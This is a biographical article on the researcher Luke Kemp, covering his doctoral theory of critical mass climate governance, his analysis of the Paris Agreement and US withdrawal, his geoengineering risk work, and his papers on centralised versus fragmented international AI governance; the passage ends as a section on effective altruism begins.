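# Luke Kemp: from climate policy at the Australian National University to existential risk at Cambridge

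## Who is Luke Kemp, and what did he argue in his doctoral work?

Luke Kemp is an Australian researcher who studies the collapse of past societies and the catastrophes that could befall the present one. He is a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, as the Californian radio station KPFA noted in July 2026 in *Luke Kemp on the History of Societal Collapse* (2026). He wrote *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse for general readers. According to the Sydney Writers' Festival profile *Luke Kemp*, he has also advised international organisations, including the World Health Organization, and led studies in foresight, the structured search for future risks. He first worked on environmental treaties, and his doctorate dealt with what other countries can do when the United States will not join one.

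An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of irreversible damage to humanity's prospects. Researchers dispute the definition, and in CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020) Kemp listed existential risk among the basic concepts that the young field still had to improve. Societal collapse is a rapid, large and lasting loss of a society's political organisation, and often of its population and economic activity. A society can collapse without threatening the species, so the two terms only partly overlap. CSER works on the larger of the two dangers. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), describes its subject as "human extinction-level risks" and ways to reduce them.

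The other institution that matters for Kemp's early work is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments agreed in 1992. The convention sets general aims and few firm obligations. Its member states meet every year to negotiate the details, and they have used it to agree the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission targets for rich countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

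Kemp's career in outline:

- 2009: he attends the Copenhagen climate summit as a student delegate.
- 2011: he completes a Bachelor of Interdisciplinary Studies with first-class honours at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra.
- 2016: he receives his doctorate from the ANU. In November of that year the Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *Luke Kemp* (2016), lists him as a lecturer in climate and environmental policy there and a freelance consultant with Vivid Economics, an economics consultancy. He later becomes a senior economist at the firm.
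- By 2020: he is a research associate at CSER.
- 2023 to 2024: he is a faculty fellow at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study in the United States, according to the institute's profile, NDIAS's *Luke Kemp*.
- 2025: he publishes *Goliath's Curse*.

### From Copenhagen to a doctorate

When asked in 2020 how he had come to CSER, Kemp began with the December 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, which he attended as a member of a university student delegation. Governments had met there to agree on a new climate treaty but failed. In the last hours, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, settled on a short text called the Copenhagen Accord. Several other delegations objected to its content and to how it was produced, and the full conference only "took note" of it. Kemp told CSER that he had seen how easily "the realpolitik of modern-day diplomacy" could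 derail the effort, and that he found the experience "both depressing and galvanising".

Kemp did not name the delegation in that interview, but the ANU took a class to the summit from a field school on climate science and policy. In *Reflections of Wongderful Adventures in Brokenhagen*, one of the students, Sue-Lin (2010), credited several people with making the trip possible, naming a "Janette" first. This was very probably Janette Lindesay, an ANU climatologist who later supervised Kemp's doctorate.

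Karen Hussey, who works on public policy, and Robert Dyball, a human ecologist, supervised him alongside Lindesay. In Berlin he worked with the political scientist Helge Jörgens. By his third year as a doctoral candidate, according to Truthout's profile *Luke Kemp*, he was a research associate of the Free University of Berlin and a research fellow of the Earth System Governance Project, an international network of social scientists who study environmental rules and institutions. The profile also said he belonged to the official youth groups at UN environmental talks and called him a "passionate environmental advocate", so he had both access to the negotiations and a stake in their result.

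Kemp's biographies give different names for his degree. CSER's *Luke Kemp* and NDIAS call it a doctorate in international relations, while the Earth System Governance Project's *Luke Kemp* and *Dr Luke Kemp*, from the University of Melbourne's Climate College, call it a doctorate in political science. The difference matters little, since most universities treat international relations as a branch of political science and Kemp's training was mixed. According to Penguin's *Luke Kemp*, he tutored or lectured at the ANU in human geography, international relations and economics.

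### The ratification straitjacket

In his thesis, dated May 2016, Kemp started from the observation that the United States often helps to write an environmental treaty, sometimes signs it, and then never becomes a party. It signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 and ratified neither. In 2020 Kemp named both as the leading examples of the dilemma he had set out to solve. He called the cause the "ratification straitjacket", a set of American institutions and political habits that together block Senate approval of most environmental treaties.

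The best-known part of the straitjacket is constitutional. A president may ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have consented. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can stop it, and each state has two senators whatever its population. The second obstacle is the general US practice of having domestic law in place before taking on an international duty. A climate treaty with firm targets therefore needs a climate law first, and that law has to pass both houses of Congress. Republican senators have also mostly opposed binding environmental treaties, and companies that stand to lose from them have lobbied against both the treaties and the domestic laws that would carry them out.

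The Kyoto Protocol faced all three obstacles. In July 1997, months before governments finished the protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate agreement that bound rich countries alone or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol the following year but never sent it to the Senate. Partisanship does not easily explain the unanimous vote, since every Democrat present supported the resolution too. The vote fits better with the wider claim that there are several obstacles in a row, and that removing one leaves the others in place.

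The straitjacket also changes what other governments do. If negotiators believe that a treaty without the United States is worthless, they will weaken the text until an American president can accept it. The Senate may still refuse, leaving them with a weak treaty and no American participation. Kemp saw this happening before the Paris conference, and in *Bypassing the ‘ratification straitjacket’* (2016) he noted a strong shift in the negotiations "to appease US interests".

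### How he studied it, and the four papers

Kemp did fieldwork at three UN meetings: the Rio+20 summit on sustainable development in June 2012, and the UNFCCC conferences in Doha later that year and in Warsaw in 2013. His interviews were anonymous, which suits a field where people rarely criticise their own government's position on the record. However, readers cannot check who said what or how typical the speakers were.

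To put the pieces together, Kemp drew causal loop diagrams, a tool from the study of complex systems. The analyst writes down the variables, draws arrows from cause to effect, and marks whether each pair moves in the same direction or in opposite ones. A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point is a feedback loop. Negative feedback dampens the original change, while positive feedback strengthens it, even when the result is harmful, as in a bank run. The diagrams make assumptions visible and can reveal loops that a list of causes would hide. They show the direction of each influence but not its size, so a diagram alone cannot show which of two opposing loops will dominate.

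The thesis rests on four papers, and the Earth System Governance Project lists where each appeared. *Realpolitik and Reform at Rio+20*, a 2014 working paper, extends Kemp's problem beyond climate change to the attempt to reform the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Many governments, led by those in Europe and Africa, wanted to make UNEP a full UN agency. The United States and others opposed this, and the summit instead strengthened UNEP and gave every state a seat on its governing body.

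In *Framework for the Future* (2015), Kemp considered majority voting in the climate talks. The members of the UNFCCC have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive matters, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined states can block the rest, as they did in Copenhagen. Majority voting would take that power away. But governments would have to adopt the new rule by consensus, and those that gain most from a veto have the least reason to give it up.

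In the third paper, on the straitjacket itself, Kemp examines how the United States could join a climate treaty without the Senate. He found two legal tools. The first is the sole-executive agreement, an international commitment that a president makes on presidential authority alone. The second is section 115 of the Clean Air Act, which lets the federal government require American states to cut their pollution if it endangers people in another country, provided that country gives the United States essentially the same protection. Because section 115 is already law, a president could in principle meet an international climate commitment without new legislation. No administration has yet used it against greenhouse gases.

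Neither tool works with every kind of treaty. A president can hardly sign alone an agreement that lays new binding targets on the whole American economy. Kemp's point is that the negotiators can design the treaty around the tools, with different parts that carry different legal force and have different members, an arrangement known as variable geometry. He built two models for the agreement then due in 2015:

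| | Modified pledge and review | Critical mass governance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | Each state sets its own target, and the parties review progress without penalties | Several separate protocols, each on one issue |
| How states become bound | By their own pledges | By vote, with a right to opt out |
| How the United States takes part | Sole-executive agreement | Bilateral deals with other major emitters through section 115, and sole-executive agreements under two older treaties |

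The two older treaties are the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The United States already belongs to both, so a president who acts within them can rely on the Senate's earlier consent. Kemp judged the second model better because it appeared to offer the best combination of American participation and an effective treaty. Its voting-based protocols also draw on his paper about majority voting. They let a majority move ahead while states that object opt out instead of blocking the others.

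Kemp's design protects a treaty from the Senate, but the next president can end American participation unilaterally, as later happened with the Paris Agreement. Kemp had in mind a president who was increasingly ready to use executive power and who faced a newly Republican Congress. The fourth paper, *US-Proofing the Paris Climate Agreement* (2016), addresses the danger that a change of president poses to a treaty.

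### Critical mass governance

Kemp presents critical mass governance as a design for one treaty in the third paper, and as a general theory in the thesis as a whole. He argues that a group of willing states that includes a great power can begin to cooperate without waiting for everyone else, and that its cooperation will spread if the group is large enough. In the inclusive form of the theory, the group keeps a legal place for the United States through agreements that a president can make without the Senate. In the exclusive form, the group goes ahead without the United States and relies on its own weight to draw others in, or at least to make their absence matter less.

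Kemp's argument depends on the claim that cooperation spreads, which he attributes to four kinds of feedback: economic, political, institutional and environmental. Climate change is an example of how each might work, though each also has an opposing feedback loop that discourages cooperation.

The economic feedback is the easiest to observe. When a large group of countries buys solar panels or batteries, manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply, and prices also fall for countries that did not sign the agreement. Carbon leakage counteracts this, because the group's emissions cuts cause emissions to rise elsewhere. Factories may move to places with looser rules, and lower demand for coal and oil inside the group can push down the world price, so outsiders burn more.

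Political feedback arises when firms that earn money from clean energy lobby to keep the policies that favour them. Action abroad also weakens the argument, prominent in the 1997 Senate vote, that other countries are doing nothing. Firms that lose from these policies will organise too, and at the start they are usually richer than the clean energy firms.

Institutions can also encourage countries to join by offering members benefits that outsiders lack. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. But a small club could also draw attention away from the UN talks and leave poorer states without a voice.

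Environmental feedback helps a young coalition the least. Cuts in carbon dioxide emissions take decades to noticeably limit warming, so no government can point to a cooler summer as a result. Warming also triggers feedbacks, such as the release of carbon from thawing frozen ground, that make delay more harmful.

States will respond to these pressures differently, and Kemp uses a typology from the American political scientist Randall Schweller to describe how. In the 1990s Schweller sorted states by how much they would sacrifice to keep what they have and how much to gain more. Lions are strong states that are content with the existing order and will sacrifice a great deal to defend it. Wolves want to overturn that order and take great risks to do so. Lambs are weak and will sacrifice little for either purpose. Jackals want more than they have but let others lead, then follow for a share of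 the gains. Schweller argued that many states join the stronger side in the hope of gain, contrary to the belief that they do so mainly out of fear.

A theory of critical mass needs some countries to join a climate coalition for profit. If only fear or duty brought countries in, the coalition would stop growing once the committed members had joined. If profit brings them in, a lion that builds a large enough market will attract jackals, which care little about the climate but want investment and export orders. Lambs, many of them poor and highly exposed to warming, can add votes and legitimacy but cannot bear the costs. A wolf may stay hostile whatever the others do. The labels come from the study of war and alliances, and they fit climate policy less neatly because the same government can be a lion on trade and a wolf on oil.

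### The free-rider objection

Economists have a standard reason to doubt all of this. A stable climate benefits every country, including those that do nothing to protect it, so each country does best if the others cut emissions and it does not.

Suppose it costs a country $30 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide, and doing so prevents $100 of damage worldwide, $10 of it within the country's own borders. The world gains $70 from the cut, but the country that makes it loses $20. If every country is in that position, none will act. On this view, a coalition that goes first only makes it easier for the rest to do nothing, and leakage then reduces what the coalition achieves.

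Kemp argues that early movers set off feedbacks that change the costs and benefits, which the free-rider argument treats as fixed. A great power matters partly because of its size. If $35 of the $100 falls within its own borders, it gains from a $30 cut even when no other country joins in. Its purchases then bring the price down. Once a tonne costs $8 to avoid, the country that would have lost $20 comes out $2 ahead, so it can act from self-interest alone.

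Kemp relies on two bodies of research on leakage. Economic models estimate it at 5 to 20 per cent, so for every 100 tonnes a coalition cuts, emissions elsewhere rise by 5 to 20 tonnes and global emissions still fall by 80 to 95 tonnes. Studies of what happened after countries introduced climate policies found no statistically significant leakage.

These figures partly support Kemp. They are strong evidence against the claim that a coalition's efforts are futile, since leakage would have to be close to 100 per cent to cancel them. But the after-the-fact studies cover a period when carbon prices were mostly low and governments shielded their most exposed industries, often with free emission permits, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a much stricter policy. Low leakage also addresses only half of the objection, because outsiders might still do nothing to cut their emissions even if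 they don't raise them in response to the coalition. To answer that half, Kemp needs the positive feedbacks to be strong, which the leakage evidence does not measure.

Kemp made limited claims for the design. In the third paper, he wrote that there is "no single solution" to the problem of American participation, and he made the executive route conditional on a treaty designed to allow it. The theory also requires a great power willing to start. Without the United States, there are very few candidates, and a coalition too small to move prices or markets would face the original free-rider problem.

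## What did he do as a lecturer, economist and adviser, and how has his view of the Paris Agreement held up?

Kemp's thesis was about groups of states, but much of his paid work in Australia was about what a single government could do at home and what it would cost. He lectured at ANU's Fenner School of Environment and Society and Crawford School of Public Policy. Earth System Governance lists the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, Australia's foreign ministry and the conservation group WWF-Australia among his consulting clients.

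### Costs, carbon markets and net-zero scenarios

In 2015 the Australian government was deciding which emissions target to take to the Paris conference. Kemp, still a doctoral candidate, wrote two reports for WWF-Australia with Frank Jotzo, an economist who directed the ANU's Centre for Climate Economics and Policy. The first reviewed existing research. According to WWF-Australia's *Australia can cut emissions deeply and the cost is low* (2015), its main finding was that the country could reach 100 per cent renewable energy and zero net emissions by 2050. Australia would have to use energy more efficiently, generate electricity without carbon emissions, replace the direct burning of fuel with electricity, and improve its industrial processes.

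RenewEconomy's *Australia can achieve deep emissions cuts, 100% renewables by 2050* reported that all the major modelling studies had Australia's economy growing to about two and a half times its size by 2050 while emissions fell steeply. The cuts may still cost something, but an economy growing that fast makes up a loss of 3 per cent of its output in little more than a year.

In the second report, *Delaying climate action would be costly for Australia and the world*, Kemp and Jotzo (2015) examined the cost of delay. They wrote in *Wait and pay*, an article in The Conversation, that a range of models suggested keeping to the same carbon budget could cost two or three times as much if the world waited 15 years. Delay raises the cost because firms go on building power stations and factories that last for decades, and then have to scrap them early. The models assumed that the whole world delayed,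 so they do not show what delay by Australia alone would cost.

In the same year Kemp, Jotzo and Penny Sackett, an astronomer and former chief scientist of Australia, compared the climate policies of the Australian Capital Territory, the self-governing territory around Canberra, with those of other sub-national governments. They wrote the comparison for the territory's Climate Change Council.

At Vivid Economics, Kemp was lead author of a chapter on building an international carbon market after the Paris Agreement, for the World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2016*. In such a market, a country where cutting emissions is expensive can pay for cuts elsewhere and count them towards its own target. If avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $60 in one country and $20 in another, both gain from a trade at $40, provided that only the buyer counts the cut.

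He also wrote *Net Zero in New Zealand* (2017) with four co-authors, a Vivid report for GLOBE-NZ, a cross-party group of 35 members of the country's parliament. It set out scenarios for reaching net-zero domestic emissions in the second half of the century. This is hard for New Zealand because about half its emissions come from farming, mostly methane from livestock, and cleaner electricity doesn't reduce those.

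### What he told Parliament

The Australian government can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament, but a cross-party committee examines the treaty first. For the Paris Agreement, the committee held four public hearings and considered almost 50 submissions, according to the Australian Government's *Ratification of the Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2016). Kemp gave evidence to the committee in Canberra.

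Josh Wilson, a Labor member of the committee, quoted Kemp in a speech to the House of Representatives. According to Wilson (2016), in *Committee Report*, Kemp had pointed the committee to an analysis by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates national climate policies. The group warned that warming would exceed 3 to 4°C if most countries followed Australia's approach. Australia had promised to cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2030, and its policies were not on course to do even that. When the committee asked how to close the gap, Kemp said that every economics textbook recommended a price on carbon, but that he did not think one was politically feasible at the time.

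The committee recommended ratification, and Australia ratified on 10 November 2016, two days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. In Scimex's *Australia ratifies Paris climate agreement* (2016), Kemp called ratification "an important step forward, but not enough", and asked for a target of net zero by 2050 and the return of the carbon price that Australia had abolished in 2014. Australia has since adopted the target but not an economy-wide carbon price.

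Kemp did not think that ratification proved much. Kyoto took eight years to enter into force and Paris took less than one, under similar conditions. In *Paris climate agreement comes into force*, Kemp (2016) wrote that the most likely reason was that Paris required so little of states that they had hardly any reason to refuse.

### Why he expected Paris to fail

The Paris Agreement works by pledge and review. Each state writes its own climate pledge, reports on its progress and submits a new pledge every five years. A global stocktake, also held every five years, reviews collective progress. A state must have a pledge and pursue policies aimed at meeting it, but it breaks no law if it falls short, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish it.

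States had rejected pledge and review when it appeared in the Copenhagen Accord. Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, attributes its return partly to the limits that US domestic politics placed on the negotiators. This ratification straitjacket left the agreement dependent on persuasion. Falkner (2016), in the broadly sympathetic *The Paris Agreement*, argued that the new system would have to mobilise international and domestic pressure to make a difference.

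Kemp treated the Paris Agreement as a set of feedback loops. In principle, a review exposes a weak pledge, critics shame the government, and the next pledge is stronger. Investors also see policy tightening and move money into clean energy, which makes the next round of cuts cheaper. In a talk at the University of Melbourne, *Why Paris Will Probably Fail and How to Make It Work*, he argued that neither strong evidence nor theory supported these mechanisms.

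Kemp based his case against the ratchet, the rule that each pledge should go further than the last, on its legal wording. In the agreement, a new pledge "will" represent a progression, but treaty drafters normally write "shall" to create a duty. Kemp was not consistent about this, writing in his newspaper-style articles of 2016 and 2017 that states were bound to submit tougher pledges.

Kemp doubted that peer pressure would work, citing Australia, where years of criticism had not stopped Tony Abbott's government from abolishing the carbon price. Sachs (2019), in *The Paris Agreement in the 2020s*, later made a similar challenge to what he called the "peer pressure proposition", noting that many states were not on track to meet even their own voluntary pledges. Kemp also saw no sign in energy markets that the treaty was influencing investors, but this was weak evidence because the agreement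 was then less than two years old.

The delays are easier to demonstrate, and they can make the cycle of reviews and pledges act too late even if it pushes countries in the right direction. The first global stocktake, in 2023, informed pledges due in 2025 for 2035. A coal plant that opened in 2016 could run for most of its first decade before those pledges were due, and for decades afterwards.

Kemp's last objection was that the Paris Agreement had no way to handle a state that left. It neither penalised outsiders nor gave them a reason to join. Its carbon market rules would shut out California if the United States withdrew, as he explained in ANU's *US Proofing the Paris Climate Agreement* (2016). He suggested trade measures like those of the Montreal Protocol, or at least a rule letting states and companies in non-member countries take part in the market. Either would have needed an amendment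 by consensus, which he thought unlikely.

Australia's record gives his argument mixed support, because its pledges got stronger but an election did more than the treaty's timetable to bring about the first increase. In 2020, when the first round of new pledges was due, the government resubmitted its old 2030 target. It rose to 43 per cent only after a change of government in 2022. In September 2025, Australia pledged a cut of 62 to 70 per cent by 2035 (Pointon, 2025).

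The warming implied by governments' pledges has also fallen. In the epilogue to his thesis, Kemp gave it as 2.7 to 3.5°C for the pledges made for Paris. By late 2025 a UN Environment Programme report put it at 2.3 to 2.5°C, according to *Climate Change Convention* (White, 2025), a British minister's answer to a parliamentary question. The same report projected about 2.8°C under policies actually in place. Both projections exceed the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C.

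It is hard to say how much of the improvement Paris caused, because clean energy also became much cheaper and many governments had domestic reasons to use it. *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025), by C2ES, an American think tank that has long defended the agreement, credits Paris with driving action and policy shifts but concedes that the world is "still off track". Kemp's forecast that Paris would miss its temperature goals looks sound so far. His stronger claim, that its mechanisms would not change what states do, remains unproven.

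### Better out than in

Trump had promised to cancel the Paris Agreement, and by May 2017 his advisers were divided over whether to leave. Most supporters of climate action wanted the United States to stay. Kemp argued in *Better out than in*, a commentary in the journal *Nature Climate Change*, that a hostile United States would do more damage inside the agreement than outside it.

He considered four risks, which he set out for general readers in *The world will be better off if Trump withdraws*, an article in The Conversation. The first two were that the United States might miss its emissions target and cut its climate aid, but staying in the agreement would prevent neither. The target was not binding, and the country had paid only $1 billion of the $3 billion it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in poorer countries. The third risk was that other states would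 follow if the United States left. Kemp thought they were more likely to reduce their efforts if they saw a member ignore its pledge without consequence. The fourth was that a member could obstruct the talks on the agreement's detailed rules, which were due to finish in 2018 and required decisions by consensus.

He also thought withdrawal offered opportunities. The European Union and China could make a stronger joint pledge, link their carbon markets and charge a common tariff on carbon-intensive imports. He expected such a bloc to be "far more effective than Paris ever could have been". The proposal was close to the exclusive form of critical mass governance in his thesis.

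A year earlier, by contrast, Kemp had warned in his thesis epilogue that an American exit could destroy the agreement's legitimacy, and in the 2016 ANU article he called Paris "fatally susceptible to a US dropout". Part of the difference is that the alternative to an exit had changed. In early 2016 it was a cooperative United States under Barack Obama, while in 2017 it was membership under a president who was dismantling climate policy anyway. Someone can consistently want the United States to stay if it cooperates and to leave if it would undermine the agreement.

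Part of the conflict remains. In 2016 Kemp wrote that America's absence had largely undermined the Kyoto Protocol. In 2017 he cited Kyoto as evidence that other states rally when America leaves, because they agreed on stronger rules at Marrakesh in 2001. He had also described universal membership as the source of the Paris treaty's legitimacy, but later called an American exit "largely symbolic". If Paris depended on symbols as heavily as he said, a symbolic exit could do it real harm. The two positions are easiest to reconcile if he had come to think that protecting Paris was not worth giving up a stronger coalition.

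Defenders of the agreement disagreed with him for different reasons. C2ES's *Let Trump claim a better deal on climate* (2017) called Paris "our best hope ever" and urged governments not to give up on bringing Trump back. Bordoff's *Withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement hurts the US* (2017) accepted that Trump's domestic plans would have held back American climate action anyway, but argued that leaving also damaged the prospects for more ambition elsewhere. A writer in the New Statesman thought an exit could slow progress but not stop it, since states had chosen their own pledges for their own reasons.

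Pickering, McGee and colleagues (2017) gave the most detailed reply in *The impact of the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, which compared the case with Kyoto. They agreed with Kemp that a wave of departures was unlikely, because a treaty that demands so little is easy to stay in. For the same reason, they expected reluctant governments to stay and do less. They also found that the states left in Kyoto had largely met their targets, but that none had raised its target to make up for the US absence. They argued that nobody could yet know whether Paris was better off without the United States, because Trump had announced the withdrawal too soon after his domestic rollback to separate the effects of the two.

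### Two exits and a return

Trump announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017, but the agreement's rules prevented it from taking effect until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden brought the United States back on 19 February 2021, so the country was outside for only three and a half months. Kemp had acknowledged in his commentary that leaving would take four years. That delay seriously weakened his argument, because the United States could still take part throughout the talks he wanted it out of.

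Those talks went better than he had feared. Governments agreed on most of the rules in December 2018, with American negotiators still taking part. Pickering and colleagues had already noticed that some career diplomats in the US delegation were still willing to be constructive. A hostile president was less of an obstacle inside the agreement than Kemp had assumed in his argument.

Kemp was right that no other member would follow the United States out. The closest case was Turkey, which had signed the agreement but not ratified it. Its president cited the loss of American climate finance as a reason to hold back, and it ratified only in 2021. China announced a goal of carbon neutrality in September 2020, while the United States was leaving, and EU leaders raised their 2030 target that December, after it had left. Both moves fit Kemp's hope for new leadership, though they also fit the New Statesman's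 view that states were acting for their own reasons.

The bloc he imagined did not form. The EU created a carbon border levy on its own, began charging it in 2026, and applies it to both Chinese and American goods. China has objected.

Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. According to Westminster Brief's *COP30*, a British minister told the House of Commons after the UN climate conference of November 2025 that the feared domino effect had not happened. By then the agreement had survived one American exit and the announcement of another, which counts heavily against the word "fatally".

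But membership is only one measure of legitimacy. Other governments had given up binding targets partly to secure American participation. Allan (2019), in *Dangerous Incrementalism of the Paris Agreement*, draws on Kemp's straitjacket to explain why they accepted such a weak treaty, and adds, "Then, they lost the US." The weak terms stayed in place after the US left.

In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States out of the UNFCCC. Kemp had considered that step in 2017 and still thought withdrawal preferable, since it would end the American veto in the wider talks. But he judged it more likely than a Paris exit to lead other countries to leave. He also thought it would be harder to reverse, because returning to the convention might require a Senate vote, whereas a later president could rejoin Paris without one.

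## Why did he move to Cambridge, and why did he come to criticise his new field?

Kemp traced his interest in existential risk to a lecture he gave at the ANU on geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the Earth's systems to limit climate change. He told CSER in 2020 that researching geoengineering became his "gateway drug to existential risk". He came to think that the world had a "Pokémon problem", after the game in which players try to catch every creature. A world that gives up its nuclear weapons can still destroy itself through climate change or a badly regulated technology, so it has to prevent every such threat.

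This explains why a specialist in climate treaties would join a centre that also works on AI and engineered diseases. But it doesn't show how much effort each threat deserves, and Kemp later disagreed with many people in his new field about that.

### Cooling the planet with particles

Kemp returned to geoengineering with Aaron Tang, a researcher at the ANU's Fenner School. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) examined stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread a substance such as sulphur dioxide in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in a similar way. The greenhouse gases would stay in the air, so the particles would only mask the warming, and aircraft would have to keep replacing them for decades.

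If the flights stopped, the particles would fall out within a year or two and the warming they had masked would appear quickly. This is called termination shock, and its size depends on how much warming the particles were masking. A programme that masked 0.3°C could end with little harm, but ending one that masked 3°C could release that warming within a decade or two, far faster than farms or ecosystems could adapt. Governments would have several months to resume the flights before the shock began.

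Tang and Kemp asked what could keep the aircraft grounded for longer than that. A solar storm like the one of 1859 could damage aircraft, satellites and power grids at once. After a nuclear war, soot would first cool the planet even more, and then the hidden warming would arrive while governments were struggling to feed people. Tang and Kemp called this a latent risk because it lies dormant until another disaster triggers it. They judged it the technology's greatest danger, and thought it highly unlikely that the particles alone would cause a catastrophe. They did not decide whether a large programme would be worse than the warming it hid, but they thought it imprudent to rely heavily on one.

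The philosopher John Halstead had taken a more favourable view in his 2018 paper *Climate change geoengineering and existential risk*. He put the chance of an environmental catastrophe from climate change at arguably around 1 per cent, thought that aerosols could eliminate it, and called the risk of termination shock overstated. Governments would have strong reasons to restart within the buffer, and they could keep spare aircraft ready. Tang and Kemp's argument therefore rests on disasters so severe that they would already be killing many people. Such disasters are rare, but termination shock might then prevent recovery, and researchers who care mainly about extinction have reason to take that seriously.

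### The foresight post

CSER hired Kemp in 2018 as a postdoctoral research associate and assigned him to the horizon-scanning and foresight part of a programme called Managing Extreme Technological Risks. He wanted to use systems approaches to forecast technological dangers, much as he had used causal loop diagrams to study treaties.

Two CSER vacancies from that year resemble his job. *We're hiring!* (2018), from March, advertised a nine-month post. *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate* closed on 16 September and offered funding until August 2020. The second is the closer match, since it required leading at least one horizon scan and Kemp led one in 2019, but he may have joined CSER some other way.

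A horizon scan is a structured way of asking experts which developments deserve attention before they become widely known. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) recruited 38 people from six continents for *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* and asked each for two to five issues that were new, plausible and likely to matter a great deal. After merging duplicates, they had 83 issues.

The experts then scored each issue privately from 0 to 1,000. Some people spread their scores more widely than others, so the team converted each score into a z-score, which measures how far it lies from that person's average relative to how much their scores typically vary. If two experts both average 500, a score of 600 from one whose scores typically vary by 50 counts as much as 900 from one whose scores typically vary by 200, because both have a z-score of 2.

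The 41 issues with the highest average scores went to a workshop in Cambridge on 9 October 2019, which 25 of the experts attended. At least two people had researched each issue in advance as "cynics", and whoever had proposed it kept quiet until three others had spoken. The zoologist William Sutherland ran the discussions, and Kemp was one of two note-takers. After about ten minutes on each issue, the group scored it again in secret, and the top 20 made the final list. Eleven of these had been outside the top 20 in the first round, so the discussion changed many people's judgement.

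The team also appointed secret devil's advocates to propose more speculative issues. Four of their nine suggestions reached the final 20, far more than their share. But their issues were hardly more novel, since 68 per cent of participants had already heard of them, compared with 70 per cent for all issues. The method organises expert opinion well, though it will only become clear later whether the experts picked the right issues. Kemp and colleagues recommended checking the accuracy of later scans.

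One of the 20 issues was the growing power of philanthropists over biological research. Donors can support unusual work that governments avoid, but they are less accountable to the public and may concentrate money on a few groups. Kemp soon made a similar complaint about the study of existential risk.

CSER lists Kemp as first author of a later horizon scan for global public health and of a report for the World Health Organization on technologies that people could use for good or harm.

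### One institution for AI, or many?

Kemp turned to AI within months of his appointment. In *A Proposal for International AI Governance*, Kemp, Cihon and colleagues (2019) advised a UN panel on digital cooperation to base international AI governance on a UN regime that would anticipate technical progress and regularly revise its principles. According to CSER, the panel chose the proposal as one of five to highlight from more than 150 submissions. CSER also named Carla Zoe Cremer, a visiting student in Cambridge who studied progress in AI, among the contributors. She later became Kemp's co-author in his dispute with the field.

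A year later Kemp was less sure about a central body. He wrote *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) with Peter Cihon and Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance at Oxford. The paper used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare a single global institution with a patchwork of separate ones. The question was familiar to Kemp, whose thesis had dealt with fragmented environmental treaties.

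One argument for centralisation is that a single body can have more power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental governance has no such centre, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that became a problem for climate policy. Taking part in a single body also costs less, which matters to poorer states and to campaign groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

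Slow negotiations are a drawback of a central institution for governing AI. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. AI could change a great deal during negotiations that long. A central institution also gives lobbyists one obvious target, and if it fails, it may discredit or block better attempts.

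Kemp's earlier research contributed most directly to the argument that agreements trade breadth against depth. Strict rules keep some states from joining, so rules that every state accepts tend to be weak. Cihon and colleagues cited the Paris Agreement, whose weak terms had not kept the United States in. They suggested that critical mass governance might help avoid this trade-off for AI too, with separate agreements on matters such as testing standards for autonomous weapons.

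Critical mass governance does not suit AI as well as it suits climate policy. A climate coalition without the United States still reduces emissions, but an agreement on advanced AI may control very little if the countries that build it do not join. Cihon and colleagues recognised that the leading states in AI were among those most likely to resist global rules.

Two other considerations could favour either side. When there are many institutions, a government can take an issue to whichever suits it best, a practice called forum shopping. Campaigners won a treaty against landmines this way after leaving a stalled UN process, but powerful states can use it to move an issue to a body with no real authority. Separate institutions can also come to coordinate by themselves, as happened with trade agreements, though that took decades.

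The three authors concluded that the result would depend on design, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching whether existing institutions contradicted each other, cooperated and filled gaps in the law. In a longer version, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), they applied the same trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

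They expected fragmentation to persist, and it has. *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes 2025 as the year the debate moved away from the ideal of global coherence. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, which diplomats discussed at the meeting summarised in the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Both are steps towards a common centre, but neither can make binding rules.

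### His break with effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the most effective ways to do good. It first became known for recommending charities that help the world's poorest people. Several of its leading thinkers later took up longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Much of the movement's money then went into preventing human extinction.

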